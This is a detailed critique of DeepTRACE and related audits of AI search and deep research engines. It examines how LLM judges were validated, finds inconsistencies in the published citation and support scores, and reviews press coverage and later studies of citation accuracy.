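DeepTRACE names GPT-5 as its default judge instead of GPT-4o, but its validation figures are the same as the preprint's, 0.72 and 0.62 on 100 items each. It also repeats the preprint's figures of 80,000 support judgments and 15% of pages that didn't load. Checking every pair would have taken nearly 800,000 judgments for GPT-5 Deep Research alone, and about 2.2 million for the six systems in the paper's deep research table.

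Venkit and colleagues don't say whether they repeated the human check with the new judge, and they probably didn't. The appendix describes the check as one of "GPT-4" and refers to a Section 4.2 that exists in the preprint but not in DeepTRACE. The paper also cites a 2023 study as evidence that GPT-5 and GPT-4o do well at this task, although neither model existed in 2023. The abstract still describes a judge "with validated agreement to human raters".

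GPT-5 may well be the better judge, but if it is also stricter, a change in the scores between 2024 and 2025 would partly reflect the judge and not the engines. The material changed too, from short answers to reports with dozens of sources. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) shows that an automatic check can fail on new material. Its pipeline accepted a citation without further review whenever an automatic verifier classified it as real. That step had passed validation on earlier data but failed on the new collection.

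Venkit and colleagues also write that they mitigated the judge's possible biases with manual validation, but validation only measures bias. To reduce it, they would have had to use the human labels to correct the scores or improve the judge, and they don't report doing either.

### Which way judges err

The best outside evidence on GPT-4o comes from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search technology. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with trained human assessors on 6,742 pairs of a sentence and a cited passage. Both labeled each pair as full, partial or no support, and their labels matched exactly 56% of the time. GPT-4o found at least some support in about 60% of the pairs where the assessors found none, but it found none in only about 7% of the pairs where they found full or partial support. This pattern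 is close to that of the lenient judge in the table above.

If only full support counts as a yes, GPT-4o wrongly passed about 27% of the pairs in the same data and wrongly failed about 26%, which are nearly equal rates. The audit's bias may therefore depend on how the software recorded "partial" verdicts. The correlation is also lower with the TREC labels (0.41 if partial support counts as a yes and 0.47 if it doesn't) than in the audit, so the audit's 0.62 is not a bad result for GPT-4o.

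"Wrongly" here means that the assessors disagreed with GPT-4o, and the assessors weren't always right. Thakur and colleagues had another person re-read 537 of the disagreements without seeing either label. For the pairs that the assessors had labelled from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the first assessor 31% of the time. Some assessors had overlooked evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage, and others had apparently relied on what they already knew. The audit's annotators had to read entire web pages, where evidence is even easier to miss.

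Other AI judges also seem to be lenient with deep research reports. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with human experts on the same claims. The model and the experts agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support and 75% on whether a citation supported its claim, and the model was usually more lenient.

In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) used three AI models to judge whether 11,943 claims by Gemini 2.5 Pro were supported by the YouTube videos it cited. The share of unsupported claims ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%, depending on the judge. GPT-5.2 was the strictest. Of the 102 claims one human annotator checked, it rejected 12 that the annotator had accepted. Grok 4.1 Fast mostly made the opposite error, accepting claims that a human had rejected. Each judge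 agreed with the human annotators at least 80% of the time, so judges with respectable agreement rates can still produce results that differ fivefold.

Automatic judges agree mainly on the easy cases. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) ran three automatic verifiers, one of them GPT-4o, on 300 cited sentences. They largely agreed on which citations had support, but 60% to 80% of the citations that one verifier flagged as unsupported were judged supported by another. A rate of unsupported citations therefore means little unless the report names the judge and gives its instructions, and rates from different judges aren't comparable.

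Rankings are more robust than rates to a judge's errors, because a judge that is equally lenient with every engine can still identify the best one. In the TREC comparison, GPT-4o and the assessors ranked the competing systems in a similar order despite their many disagreements about individual pairs.

The judge also has to be equally lenient with every engine. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested judges on exam questions and found that how well they marked could depend on which model had written the answers. On biology questions, one judge was barely better than chance with one model's answers and clearly better with another's. Fiedler also found a case where correcting both models' scores with the same error rates gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model. In the audit, even a judge that was equally lenient with every pair of statement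 and source would be more lenient with engines that list more sources, because each unsupported statement would have more chances to pass.

### What a sound check needs

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of medical claims, shows that proper reporting takes little space. Two annotators labelled 70 pairs of a claim and a quotation, chosen to include enough of each verdict, and the paper prints the full table of their verdicts and the judge's. The judge disagreed with one annotator six times and the other eight times, and was stricter every time. Choosing the pairs this way matters because if only 5% of an engine's pairs have support, a random sample of 100 will contain about five of them, too few to show how often the judge misses support.

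A larger check is also feasible. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures in AI search, used 200 samples for each of its five kinds of label, with three annotators per sample, and reported how well the annotators agreed with each other. Its judge, GPT-4o mini, was a smaller and cheaper model than the audit's. The judge's agreement with the majority of annotators was 0.79 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The task was different, so this doesn't show that the smaller model is better at reading sources.

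With separate error rates, an auditor can correct a raw score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula:

corrected score = (raw score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of good items that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of bad items that it rejects. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of accurate citations and rejects 70% of inaccurate ones. An engine with a raw citation accuracy of 60% would have a corrected score of 50%, and one with 84% would have a corrected score of 90%, so this judge's raw scores are too high for bad engines and too low for good ones. In a similar example, about 200 human labels were enough to reduce the margin of error to plus or minus five points.

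The formula suits citation accuracy, which is an average over individual pairs, but it doesn't work directly for unsupported statements, where the verdict on any one source can change the outcome. For those, annotators should check some statements against every listed source.

The people who check the judge should also know the subject. Hwang and colleagues found that experts agreed less with the judge on whether claims were fully supported when the questions came from the experts' own research, perhaps because they expected more of the evidence. The audit's annotators were professional annotators or computer science students, but some of its questions are about hydrology and medicine. The audit's 21 participants would have been ideal for checking the judge's scores on their own questions.

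Fiedler advises checking the judge separately for each system, which would multiply the work by nine for DeepTRACE. If two people each labelled 200 pairs per system, at five minutes a pair, they would need 300 hours in total. That would cost $7,500 at the team's rate of $25 an hour.

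## Reading the scores from 2024 and 2025

Small differences between engines mean little because the judge makes errors and the number of questions is limited. The one-sidedness score is based on only 168 debate questions, so a failure rate of 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The papers give no margins of error and instead sort each score into one of three grades.

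### The grades

Venkit and colleagues use the same thresholds for the 2024 and 2025 results:

| Measure | Acceptable | Borderline | Problematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers | Below 20% | 20% to 40% | 40% or more |
| Overconfident answers | Below 20% | 20% to 40% | 40% or more |
| Relevant statements | 90% or more | 70% to 90% | Below 70% |
| Uncited sources | Below 5% | 5% to 10% | 10% or more |
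| Unsupported statements | Below 10% | 10% to 25% | 25% or more |
| Source necessity | 80% or more | 60% to 80% | Below 60% |
| Citation accuracy | 90% or more | 50% to 90% | Below 50% |
| Citation thoroughness | 50% or more | 20% to 50% | Below 20% |

In the 2026 version of DeepTRACE, Venkit and colleagues write that the thresholds come from "tolerance ranges" they observed in the user study. They don't explain how they observed these ranges, and the published description of the sessions doesn't mention asking people how many errors they would put up with. The appendix gives a more common-sense argument that occasional one-sidedness may do little harm, but an engine that can't support a quarter of its statements has a serious problem. The team chose a more lenient standard for thoroughness and expects to raise its standard for citation accuracy as the technology improves.

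The 2026 version also calls the grades illustrative and bases its comparisons on the raw numbers. Those are a better guide for readers too, because the borderline band for citation accuracy is so wide that engines with 51% and 89% accuracy get the same grade. The team also misapplied its own thresholds in places. You.com and Bing Copilot gave one-sided answers about half the time, which the table counts as problematic, but the scorecard marks both as borderline.

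### The three engines in 2024

Venkit and colleagues report these scores for the 909 answers:

| | Perplexity | Bing Copilot | You.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources listed per answer | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Statements per answer | 18.8 | 10.5 | 13.9 |
| Citations per statement | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| One-sided answers | 83.4% | 48.7% | 51.6% |
| Overconfident answers | 81.6% | 29.5% | 19.4% |
| Relevant statements | 82.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% |
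| Uncited sources | 8.4% | 36.2% | 1.1% |
| Unsupported statements | 31.6% | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Source necessity | 68.9% | 50.4% | 69.0% |
| Citation accuracy | 49.0% | 65.8% | 68.3% |
| Citation thoroughness | 23.0% | 20.5% | 24.4% |

The team ranks You.com slightly ahead of Copilot, with Perplexity last. By the printed thresholds, You.com has two acceptable scores (uncited sources and, barely, overconfidence), and the other two engines have none. The order of You.com and Copilot depends on what a user cares about, since Copilot left fewer statements unsupported while You.com cited every source it listed.

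Some answers seem to be missing from the one-sidedness scores. No whole number of answers out of 168 gives 51.6%, 48.7% or 83.4%. Together with the overconfidence scores, these percentages fit 155 answers for You.com, 156 for Copilot and 163 for Perplexity. Perhaps the scripts or the judge failed on the rest. A dozen missing answers would not move Perplexity out of last place, but the papers should have mentioned them.

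Perplexity wrote the longest answers and was by far the most one-sided. This is surprising because a longer answer has more room for a con statement, and one is enough for an answer to count as balanced. Perplexity apparently used the extra length to give more reasons for the side that the question favoured.

On expertise questions, the three engines were about equally confident, with between 79% and 85% of their answers getting the judge's top rating for confidence. On debate questions, 95% of Perplexity's answers still got the top rating, but You.com and Copilot toned down their language, and only a third of You.com's answers and half of Copilot's got it. As a result, 98% of Perplexity's one-sided answers also counted as overconfident, compared with 61% of Copilot's and 38% of You.com's.

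Copilot listed four sources per answer but cited only about 2.6 of them, and its statements needed only about two. Venkit and colleagues first suggest that Copilot left fewer statements unsupported because it listed more sources, but then write that the additional sources do not improve the answer's factual backing. The second claim fits the numbers better, because Copilot's answers needed fewer sources than You.com's (about 2.4) or Perplexity's (about 2.3). Perhaps Copilot left fewer statements unsupported because it wrote the shortest answers and so had fewer claims to support.

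Perplexity's score for uncited sources doesn't match the user study. In the study sessions, Perplexity always listed five sources and left nearly half of them uncited. In the automated run, it listed 3.4 on average and left 8% uncited, while the other two engines' results hardly changed. Perplexity may have changed its product between the two studies, or the script may have missed sources that the answer didn't cite. If the script missed sources, Perplexity's score for uncited sources is better than it should be, and its score for unsupported statements is worse, because some of the missing pages could have supported those statements.

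### How many statements had a correct citation?

None of the eight measures gives the share of relevant statements with at least one accurate citation, but the published averages set a rough upper limit on it:

upper limit = citations per statement × citation accuracy ÷ share of relevant statements

By this calculation, at most 36% of You.com's relevant statements had an accurate citation (0.4 × 68.3% ÷ 75.5%). The limit is 33% for Copilot and 30% for Perplexity. The true shares are lower if some statements had two accurate citations. The limits could be off by about five points because the papers round citations per statement to one decimal place, and combining averages adds further error. Even so, a reader who opened every citation would probably have found confirmation for only about a third of the relevant statements.

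About 70% of the relevant statements had support somewhere in the engine's list of sources. For roughly half or more of these statements, the engine had a suitable page but didn't cite it for that statement.

Some of these statements had no citation, and others cited the wrong page. Venkit and colleagues found that all three engines frequently cited the wrong source when a right one was available. They don't report how often this happened, and we can't calculate it from the averages, because all the inaccurate citations could belong to statements that no source supports.

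The distinction matters to developers because an engine has to search again or drop the claim if no listed page supports it, but only has to cite the right page if that page is already in the list. An engine might pick the wrong page because it matches citations to sentences by topic, in which case four pages about zoos would all match a sentence about zoos.

### Old answers in the 2025 paper

DeepTRACE repeats more than a few averages from the 2024 audit. All 33 numbers in the table above appear in it unchanged.

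The confidence ratings are even stronger evidence that the answers are old. In 2024, the judge gave its top rating to 106 of You.com's answers to expertise questions, 113 of Copilot's and 115 of Perplexity's. In the DeepTRACE chart, the numbers are 101, 108 and 110, exactly five fewer for each engine. The numbers for debate questions are identical in both years, at 56, 83 and 160. New answers from live products, rated by a new judge, would not produce this pattern. The team most likely dropped five expertise questions from the chart and reused the old answers along with GPT-4o's ratings of them. (The preprint server also notes that the paper by Venkit and colleagues shares text with the 2024 preprint.)

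DeepTRACE compares these engines with deep research agents, but any difference could come from the type of product, a year of progress or the change of judge. The paper would not show any improvement in Perplexity's ordinary search between August 2024 and August 2025.

The date of the fourth web-search product is also unclear. The table lists it as GPT-4.5, but the chart beside it labels it SearchGPT, the name of an OpenAI search product in 2024.

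### The newer systems

These are the DeepTRACE scores for the systems that were not in the 2024 audit. "DR" stands for deep research, and Think Deeper is the Copilot mode that the team treated as equivalent to deep research.

| | GPT-4.5 search | GPT-5 search | GPT-5 DR | You.com DR | Perplexity DR | Copilot Think Deeper | Gemini DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources listed | 3.4 | 13.5 | 18.3 | 57.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 | 33.2 |
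| Statements | 12.0 | 34.9 | 141.6 | 52.7 | 30.1 | 36.7 | 23.9 |
| Citations per statement | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| One-sided answers | 90.4% | 69.7% | 54.7% | 63.1% | 63.1% | 94.8% | 80.1% |
| Overconfident answers | 70.7% | 16.4% | 15.2% | 19.6% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 11.2% |
| Relevant statements | 85.4% | 41.1% | 87.5% | 45.5% | 22.5% | 13.2% | 12.4% |
| Uncited sources | 0.0% | 51.7% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 57.5% | 32.6% | 14.5% |
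| Unsupported statements | 47.0% | 58.9% | 12.5% | 74.6% | 97.5% | 90.2% | 53.6% |
| Source necessity | 67.3% | 32.8% | 87.5% | 63.2% | 5.5% | 31.2% | 33.1% |
| Citation accuracy | 39.8% | 31.4% | 79.1% | 72.3% | 58.0% | 62.1% | 50.3% |
| Citation thoroughness | 23.8% | 17.9% | 87.5% | 83.5% | 9.1% | 13.2% | 27.1% |

With the three older engines, this makes ten systems, but the paper counts nine and reports 2,727 answers (9 × 303). It seems to count GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 search as one product.

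The clearest improvement is in tone. All the deep research modes score below 20% for overconfidence, while GPT-4.5 scores 71% and the old Perplexity engine 82%. But a cautious answer can still leave out the other side. Copilot's Think Deeper gave one-sided answers to 94.8% of debate questions, but scored 0% for overconfidence because none of those answers got the top confidence rating.

Venkit and colleagues conclude that deep research agents "improve balance and citation correctness". The evidence for better balance is weak. Perplexity and GPT-5 gave one-sided answers less often in deep research mode than in ordinary search, but You.com's share of one-sided answers rose from 52% to 63% and Copilot's from 49% to 95%. Citation accuracy improved for three of the four, though only GPT-5's improvement was large.

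### GPT-5 deep research and the rest

GPT-5 deep research had by far the lowest share of unsupported statements in the table. It left 12.5% of its relevant statements without support, compared with 53.6% for Gemini, the next best deep research mode. GPT-5 also cited every source it listed. Its citation accuracy of 79.1% is below the team's 90% standard, but a judge that is wrong about a fifth of the time would give a similar score to an engine with perfect citations.

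GPT-5's deep research is best compared with GPT-5's web search, because the team apparently tested both at about the same time. Ordinary search left 58.9% of relevant statements unsupported, nearly five times the share for deep research. The extra searching and reading that deep research does may account for much of the gap. The gap also makes it less likely that the judge, GPT-5 by default, simply favoured text from its own family of models, because ordinary search should then have done well too.

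In the 2026 version, Venkit and colleagues add an explanation based on reading the reports, but give no counts to support it. They found that GPT-5 deep research tends to write concise, well-defined statements and cite sources that directly support them, while Perplexity's deep research mode spreads citations across loosely related pages and relies heavily on the pages it finds first. They also call Perplexity's answers verbose, which is odd because GPT-5's reports contain nearly five times as many statements.

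A long report can contain many unsupported statements even when the percentage is low. GPT-5 deep research averaged about 124 relevant statements per report, and 12.5% of them, or about 15, were unsupported. An ordinary Perplexity answer in 2024 had about five unsupported statements.

GPT-5 deep research is also one of the systems whose relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%, and it has the same score, 87.5%, for relevance, source necessity and citation thoroughness. The team probably copied a number into the wrong rows or miscalculated some of the measures. GPT-5 deep research may well be the best of these systems, as its citation accuracy also suggests, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The paper's claim of "near-ideal reliability" across several measures is too strong in any case, since more than half of the system's answers to debate questions were one-sided.

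Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the table but 40.3% in the text. The first figure would be graded borderline and the second problematic. The abstract gives a range of 40% to 80% for deep research systems, which matches the figure in the text, since no deep research mode in the table scores below 50%. The conference abstract by Venkit and colleagues repeats the range, and the 2026 paper still contains both figures.

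### The 97.5% figure

The most quoted number from DeepTRACE is the 97.5% rate of unsupported statements in Perplexity's deep research reports. This rate covers only the statements that the judge classed as relevant, which were 22.5% of the total, or about 7 of the 30 in an average report. It therefore doesn't show that nearly everything Perplexity writes is unsupported.

That alone would call for a more careful description. But the rest of Perplexity's scores make the figure hard to believe. The published averages imply roughly this for one report:

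| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant statements | 30.1 × 22.5% | 6.8 |
| Relevant statements with support | 6.8 × 2.5% | 0.17 |
| Citations | 30.1 × 0.2 | 6.0 |
| Accurate citations | 6.0 × 58.0% | 3.5 |
| Pairs in which a source supports a statement | 3.5 ÷ 9.1% | 38 |

Only about one report in six would contain a relevant statement with any support, yet the average report has 3.5 accurate citations. If all of these citations belonged to relevant statements, each supported statement would have about 20 accurate citations, but the reports list fewer than eight sources.

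The 38 supporting pairs lead to the same conclusion. Even if all 7.7 sources backed every supported relevant statement, that would account for only 1.3 pairs. The other 37 or so would have to involve statements that the judge classed as filler.

This makes little sense, because filler is supposed to be padding that no web page would support. If the sources support much of the "filler", it probably contains facts that the judge or the software mislabelled.

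Rounding can't explain the mismatch. The paper's figure of 0.2 citations per statement could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, but even at 0.15, each supported relevant statement would need about 15 accurate citations. Averaging could explain more of it. If many reports had no citations and the team left them out of the citation accuracy average, there would be fewer than 3.5 accurate citations. But the averages would have to be very misleading to bring 20 citations down to one or two.

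If the averages are roughly right, between 22% and 83% of all statements had no support. The lower figure assumes that every filler statement had support, and the upper one assumes that the support was concentrated on as few statements as possible. This range is too wide to be very useful, but it does not include 97.5%.

Another criticism of Perplexity is better supported, because it doesn't depend on which statements were relevant. Its deep research mode gave 0.2 citations per statement with 58% accuracy, so at most about one statement in eight had an accurate citation. In the 2024 run, up to one in four statements from Perplexity's ordinary search could have had one. Deep research users therefore got a longer text with fewer correct citations per statement to check it by.

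Other columns in the DeepTRACE table have similar problems:

- Copilot's Think Deeper would need about 14 accurate citations for each supported relevant statement, with fewer than four sources to cite.
- You.com's deep research reports would need about 36 sources to support only six relevant statements, although six sources would be enough at most.
- Gemini's reports average about five citations, but they supposedly cite 85% of their 33 sources, or about 28. Five citations can't point to 28 sources.

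Gemini's reports also average only 24 statements, short for deep research and not much longer than an ordinary Perplexity answer. Perhaps the script captured the full list of sources but only part of the report. The You.com ARI agent that the team added in 2026 has the same problem. It has about 66 citations per report, which supposedly cover all 199 of its sources.

The very high rates of unsupported statements for Perplexity and Copilot probably reflect the labelling more than the products, and the rates for You.com and Gemini are doubtful too. Rerunning the scoring code on a handful of Perplexity reports and reading what the judge labelled filler would be worthwhile. The mismatch was already in the September 2025 preprint, and the conference version kept the 97.5% figure.

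### The press coverage of September 2025

New Scientist covered DeepTRACE in September 2025, soon after the preprint appeared, and other outlets repeated its numbers. Fabbri's *One-third Of AI Search Answers Contain Unsupported Claims, Study Finds* reports that the New Scientist article quoted the lead author as saying of the Perplexity result, "We were definitely surprised to see that." That surprise was a good reason to check the figure against the others in its column.

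Felix Simon of the University of Oxford told the magazine that users had often complained about one-sided or misleading answers from AI systems, and that the paper offered interesting evidence of this. In *Audit Finds AI Search Frequently Makes Unsupported Claims*, Particle.news reported other outside researchers' justified concerns about the use of a language model to label the answers and about the statistical validation.

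OpenAI declined to comment. Perplexity objected to the use of its default model, presumably because its users can choose a different one. This is a fair point about what the product can do at its best, but the team meant to test the products as the public uses them, and many people never change a default setting. A stronger objection would have been that the 97.5% figure conflicts with Perplexity's own citation accuracy score.

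The percentages are shares of relevant statements, but press coverage often treated them as shares of answers. Fabbri, for example, reports that about a third of answers contained unsupported claims and that GPT-4.5 made such claims in 47% of its answers. This error made the engines look better than they were. A typical You.com answer had about ten relevant statements, and if each had a 31% chance of lacking support, about 98% of answers would contain at least one unsupported statement. Unsupported statements probably cluster in the worse answers, so the real share would be lower, but still far more than a third.

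Lifeboat Foundation's *A new study finds AI tools are often unreliable, overconfident and one-sided* correctly reports the share of statements unsupported by their cited sources, which is about a third for Perplexity, You.com and Bing Chat and 47% for GPT-4.5. BroBible's *Study* combines two measures when it reports that around a third of claims are "biased and not backed up" by the cited sources. The benchmark measures bias for whole answers, and only on debate questions.

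The "one-third" is the 33% average for the four web-search products. Fabbri also applies it to deep research agents, but the five deep research modes average 66%, though those numbers may be of limited value. Three of the four search products were also a year out of date by the time the articles appeared.

DeepTRACE doesn't assess whether sources are reliable, though several reports describe the statements as lacking support from *reliable* sources. The researchers used an existing model with written instructions as the judge, and used human labels only to check it. Particle.news incorrectly reports that they trained the judge on more than 100 human-annotated examples.

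Perplexity's 97.5% score got the least scrutiny. Fabbri describes it as a share of the agent's claims, and *AI generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors* describes it as a share of the statements in Perplexity's "long reports". Neither mentions that the score covers only the relevant statements, about seven per report.

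## Testing whether newer engines still fail

Other researchers have tested newer answer engines since the Salesforce audit. None of the tests described here reused the AEE's questions or measures, so their results cannot be compared directly with the 2024 scores. They can still show which failures persist, but only if the reader knows what each team counted.

### What an error rate counts

An auditor can count wrong answers, statements that the sources don't support, citations to the wrong page, or guesses where the engine should have declined to answer. An engine can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, if an engine gives the right year for a zoo's opening but cites a page about ticket prices, an auditor would count an error only when checking citations.

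In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang were the first to measure citation support in commercial AI search. They found that unsupported statements and mismatched citations were common. Most later teams have measured some variation of citation support.

The failure rate depends as much on whether a study counts claims or whole answers as on which type of error it counts. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) split 7,491 AI Overviews into 98,020 individual claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. But 58% of the Overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. A journalist could accurately report either figure.

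Even researchers sometimes confuse the share of statements that lack support with the share of responses that do. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites SourceCheckup, a 2025 study of medical citations by Wu and others, for the finding that 30% to 50% of individual statements may lack adequate support. Xu and colleagues describe what is probably the same study as finding that 50% to 90% of "response statements" were not fully supported. The higher range most likely refers to whole responses, since a response with even one unsupported statement is not fully supported.

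### Two tests of Google's AI Overviews

Two teams tested, five months apart, whether the pages cited in AI Overviews support what the Overviews say, and got very different results. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and found support for 89% of claims. For health searches the figure was 95%, though it came from only 74 Overviews. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, submitted 3,611 health questions between 16 and 18 September and estimated that 57% of cited statements had support.

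AI Overviews could have become much worse over the summer, but the methods differ so much that there is no need to assume it:

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches, mostly a few words long | Health questions written to test chatbots, with a median of 31 words |
| Unit | Single facts, about 13 per Overview | Longer statements, about 7 per Overview |
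| Pages checked | Every readable page the Overview cited | The pages cited for that statement |
| Statements without a citation | Included | Left out |
| Judge | Grok 4.1 Fast, a general language model | HallOumi, a model built to check claims against sources |
| Supported | 89.0% | 47.1%, or 56.7% after correction |

The choice of pages is probably the most important difference. Xu and colleagues measured something close to the AEE's unsupported statements, while Agnoli and colleagues measured something closer to its citation accuracy. An Overview that lists the right page but cites a different one passes the support test and fails the citation test. Engines in 2024 often did this, so a large gap between the two measures is to be expected.

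The judges also erred in opposite directions. When Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello compared three models as judges, Grok 4.1 Fast tended to accept claims a human had rejected. Xu and colleagues checked 100 of Grok's verdicts against human annotators, who agreed with 98, including all 60 in which Grok had found a problem. But the sample included only 40 claims that Grok had accepted, and it had been too lenient on two of them. If 5% of all the accepted claims had no support, the unsupported rate would be about 15% instead of 11%.

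The 11% rate of unsupported claims could also be too high, because Xu and colleagues did not read cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, only about 5.3% of claims would be unsupported. 11% is a reasonable central figure, but it could be off by several points either way.

HallOumi was too strict. People checked 100 of its verdicts and disagreed with 19, and in 16 of these they found support that HallOumi had missed. Agnoli and colleagues used this check to correct their result. HallOumi accepted 51 of the 67 statements that people considered supported (a sensitivity of 76.1%) and rejected 30 of the 33 that they considered unsupported (a specificity of 90.9%). The usual correction then gives:

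(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

With only 100 statements checked, the true figure could be between 45% and 69%, which is still far below 89%.

The questions probably account for some of the rest. Agnoli and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation of AI Overviews, featured in the New York Times, in which the same HallOumi model rated 67% of statements as supported, 20 percentage points above their own uncorrected figure. Question length doesn't seem to be the main reason, because the results hardly changed when the team looked only at single questions of 44 words or fewer. Perhaps no single web page gives the advice needed to answer health questions written to test a chatbot.

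Most of the failures that Xu and colleagues found were claims that the cited pages didn't mention, which made up 7.0% of all claims. The pages contradicted 2.7% of claims and disagreed with each other about 1.4%. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello saw a similar pattern in answers that cited videos, where the typical unsupported claim was an overstated conclusion or a detail nobody could verify. These errors are easy to miss because a reader who opens the source finds most of the answer there and has little reason to search for the one detail that isn't, especially in an hour-long video.

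### Citations to news articles

News organisations have run harsher tests of citations, partly because they want the credit and the visitors. In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. This made 1,600 queries. The *Columbia Journalism Review* published the results as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

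The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates of 37% for Perplexity and 94% for Grok 3. The Tow Center had deliberately chosen excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

The task was also unusual, since few people paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from. Some of the publishers had blocked the tools from reading their sites, so the test partly measured whether tools would correctly decline to answer when they couldn't see the article. The 60% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary answers are wrong.

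The broken links are harder to excuse. Across 200 Grok 3 responses, 154 citations led to error pages. The AEE skips pages that don't load, so it could easily have missed a problem like this.

The Tow Center also objected when tools cited republished copies of articles. Perplexity Pro did so for three of ten articles from the Texas Tribune, a publisher it had a partnership with. This is a loss for the Tribune, but an identical copy on another site works just as well for a reader who wants to check a fact. Whether a citation counts as wrong therefore depends on whose interests the auditor has in mind.

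A few months later, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a much larger study with the BBC. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In late May and early June 2025, the assistants answered 30 common questions, including "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "Who is the Pope?".

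The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included missing sources and sources that didn't support the claim. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%.

The 45% is an average across four products that differed widely. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing, while the other three had them in 30% to 37%. The broadcasters also told the assistants to use their own content where possible, which ordinary users don't do, and they have a stake in how AI companies treat that content. But some of the mistakes were clear-cut. Weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named him as the current pope, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer.

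The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so its share of the answers allows a rare before-and-after comparison. The proportion with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237, too large a drop to attribute to chance. The proportion with inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the BBC also switched from paid to free versions of three assistants between the rounds and changed some of its definitions.

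In its press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted figures from the 2025 study, which by then described products more than a year old.

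### Wrong answers

Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights in September 2025. Its experts scored the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Perplexity got the highest overall score, 71 out of 100, and Meta AI got the lowest, 55. ChatGPT got 64. The overall scores combine all five criteria, so Perplexity's 71 doesn't mean that 29% of its answers were wrong. Google's AI Overviews scored 70, which may overstate their quality, because Google produced an Overview for only 28 of the 40 questions and may not have produced one for the harder questions.

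Perplexity also had the fewest significant problems in the EBU study but came last in the Salesforce audit. Which engine is "the most reliable" depends on what is measured. The Salesforce team marked Perplexity down heavily for one-sided and overconfident answers to debate questions, and neither of the later studies tested for these in the same way.

Suzgun and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, ran the most careful of these accuracy tests. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they had a model write 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC stories in six languages. They put the questions to six chatbots with web search on and collected 12,600 answers. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

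This is impressive for events only hours old. On an earlier test built from news quizzes, the best systems with search scored about 60% in 2022 and a little over 80% in 2024. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but at least some of the gain is very likely real.

However, the multiple-choice format raised the chatbots' scores a lot. When Suzgun and colleagues gave the same chatbots one day's questions without the answer options, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%, and the error rate more than doubled. They also sent the questions through the companies' programming interfaces, which may not behave exactly like the apps people use.

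Their most quoted finding is that search caused most of the errors. Of 1,497 wrong answers, 38.8% came from failing to find anything relevant. In another 32.7%, the chatbot found a page on the right topic with different details and answered from that. For instance, a BBC Hindi article said Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners. English-language sources say 10% to 12%, and a chatbot that found one of them answered 10%. Only 3.3% of errors came from misreading the right page.

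The test almost guaranteed a result like this because each question asked for a detail from a particular new article. A chatbot that found neither the article nor another report of the detail was unlikely to answer correctly. The three models that sorted the errors also all agreed on only 54.5% of them. On long-standing topics, the 2024 engines often found a suitable page but didn't cite it, which a better search would not fix. The 71.5% is therefore not a reliable measure of what goes wrong in answers generally.

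Agnoli and colleagues took a third approach and marked AI Overviews against criteria written by physicians. They used questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which each question has its own marking scheme, and GPT-4.1 did the marking. The Overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. Most of the accuracy points they lost were for omissions rather than false statements.

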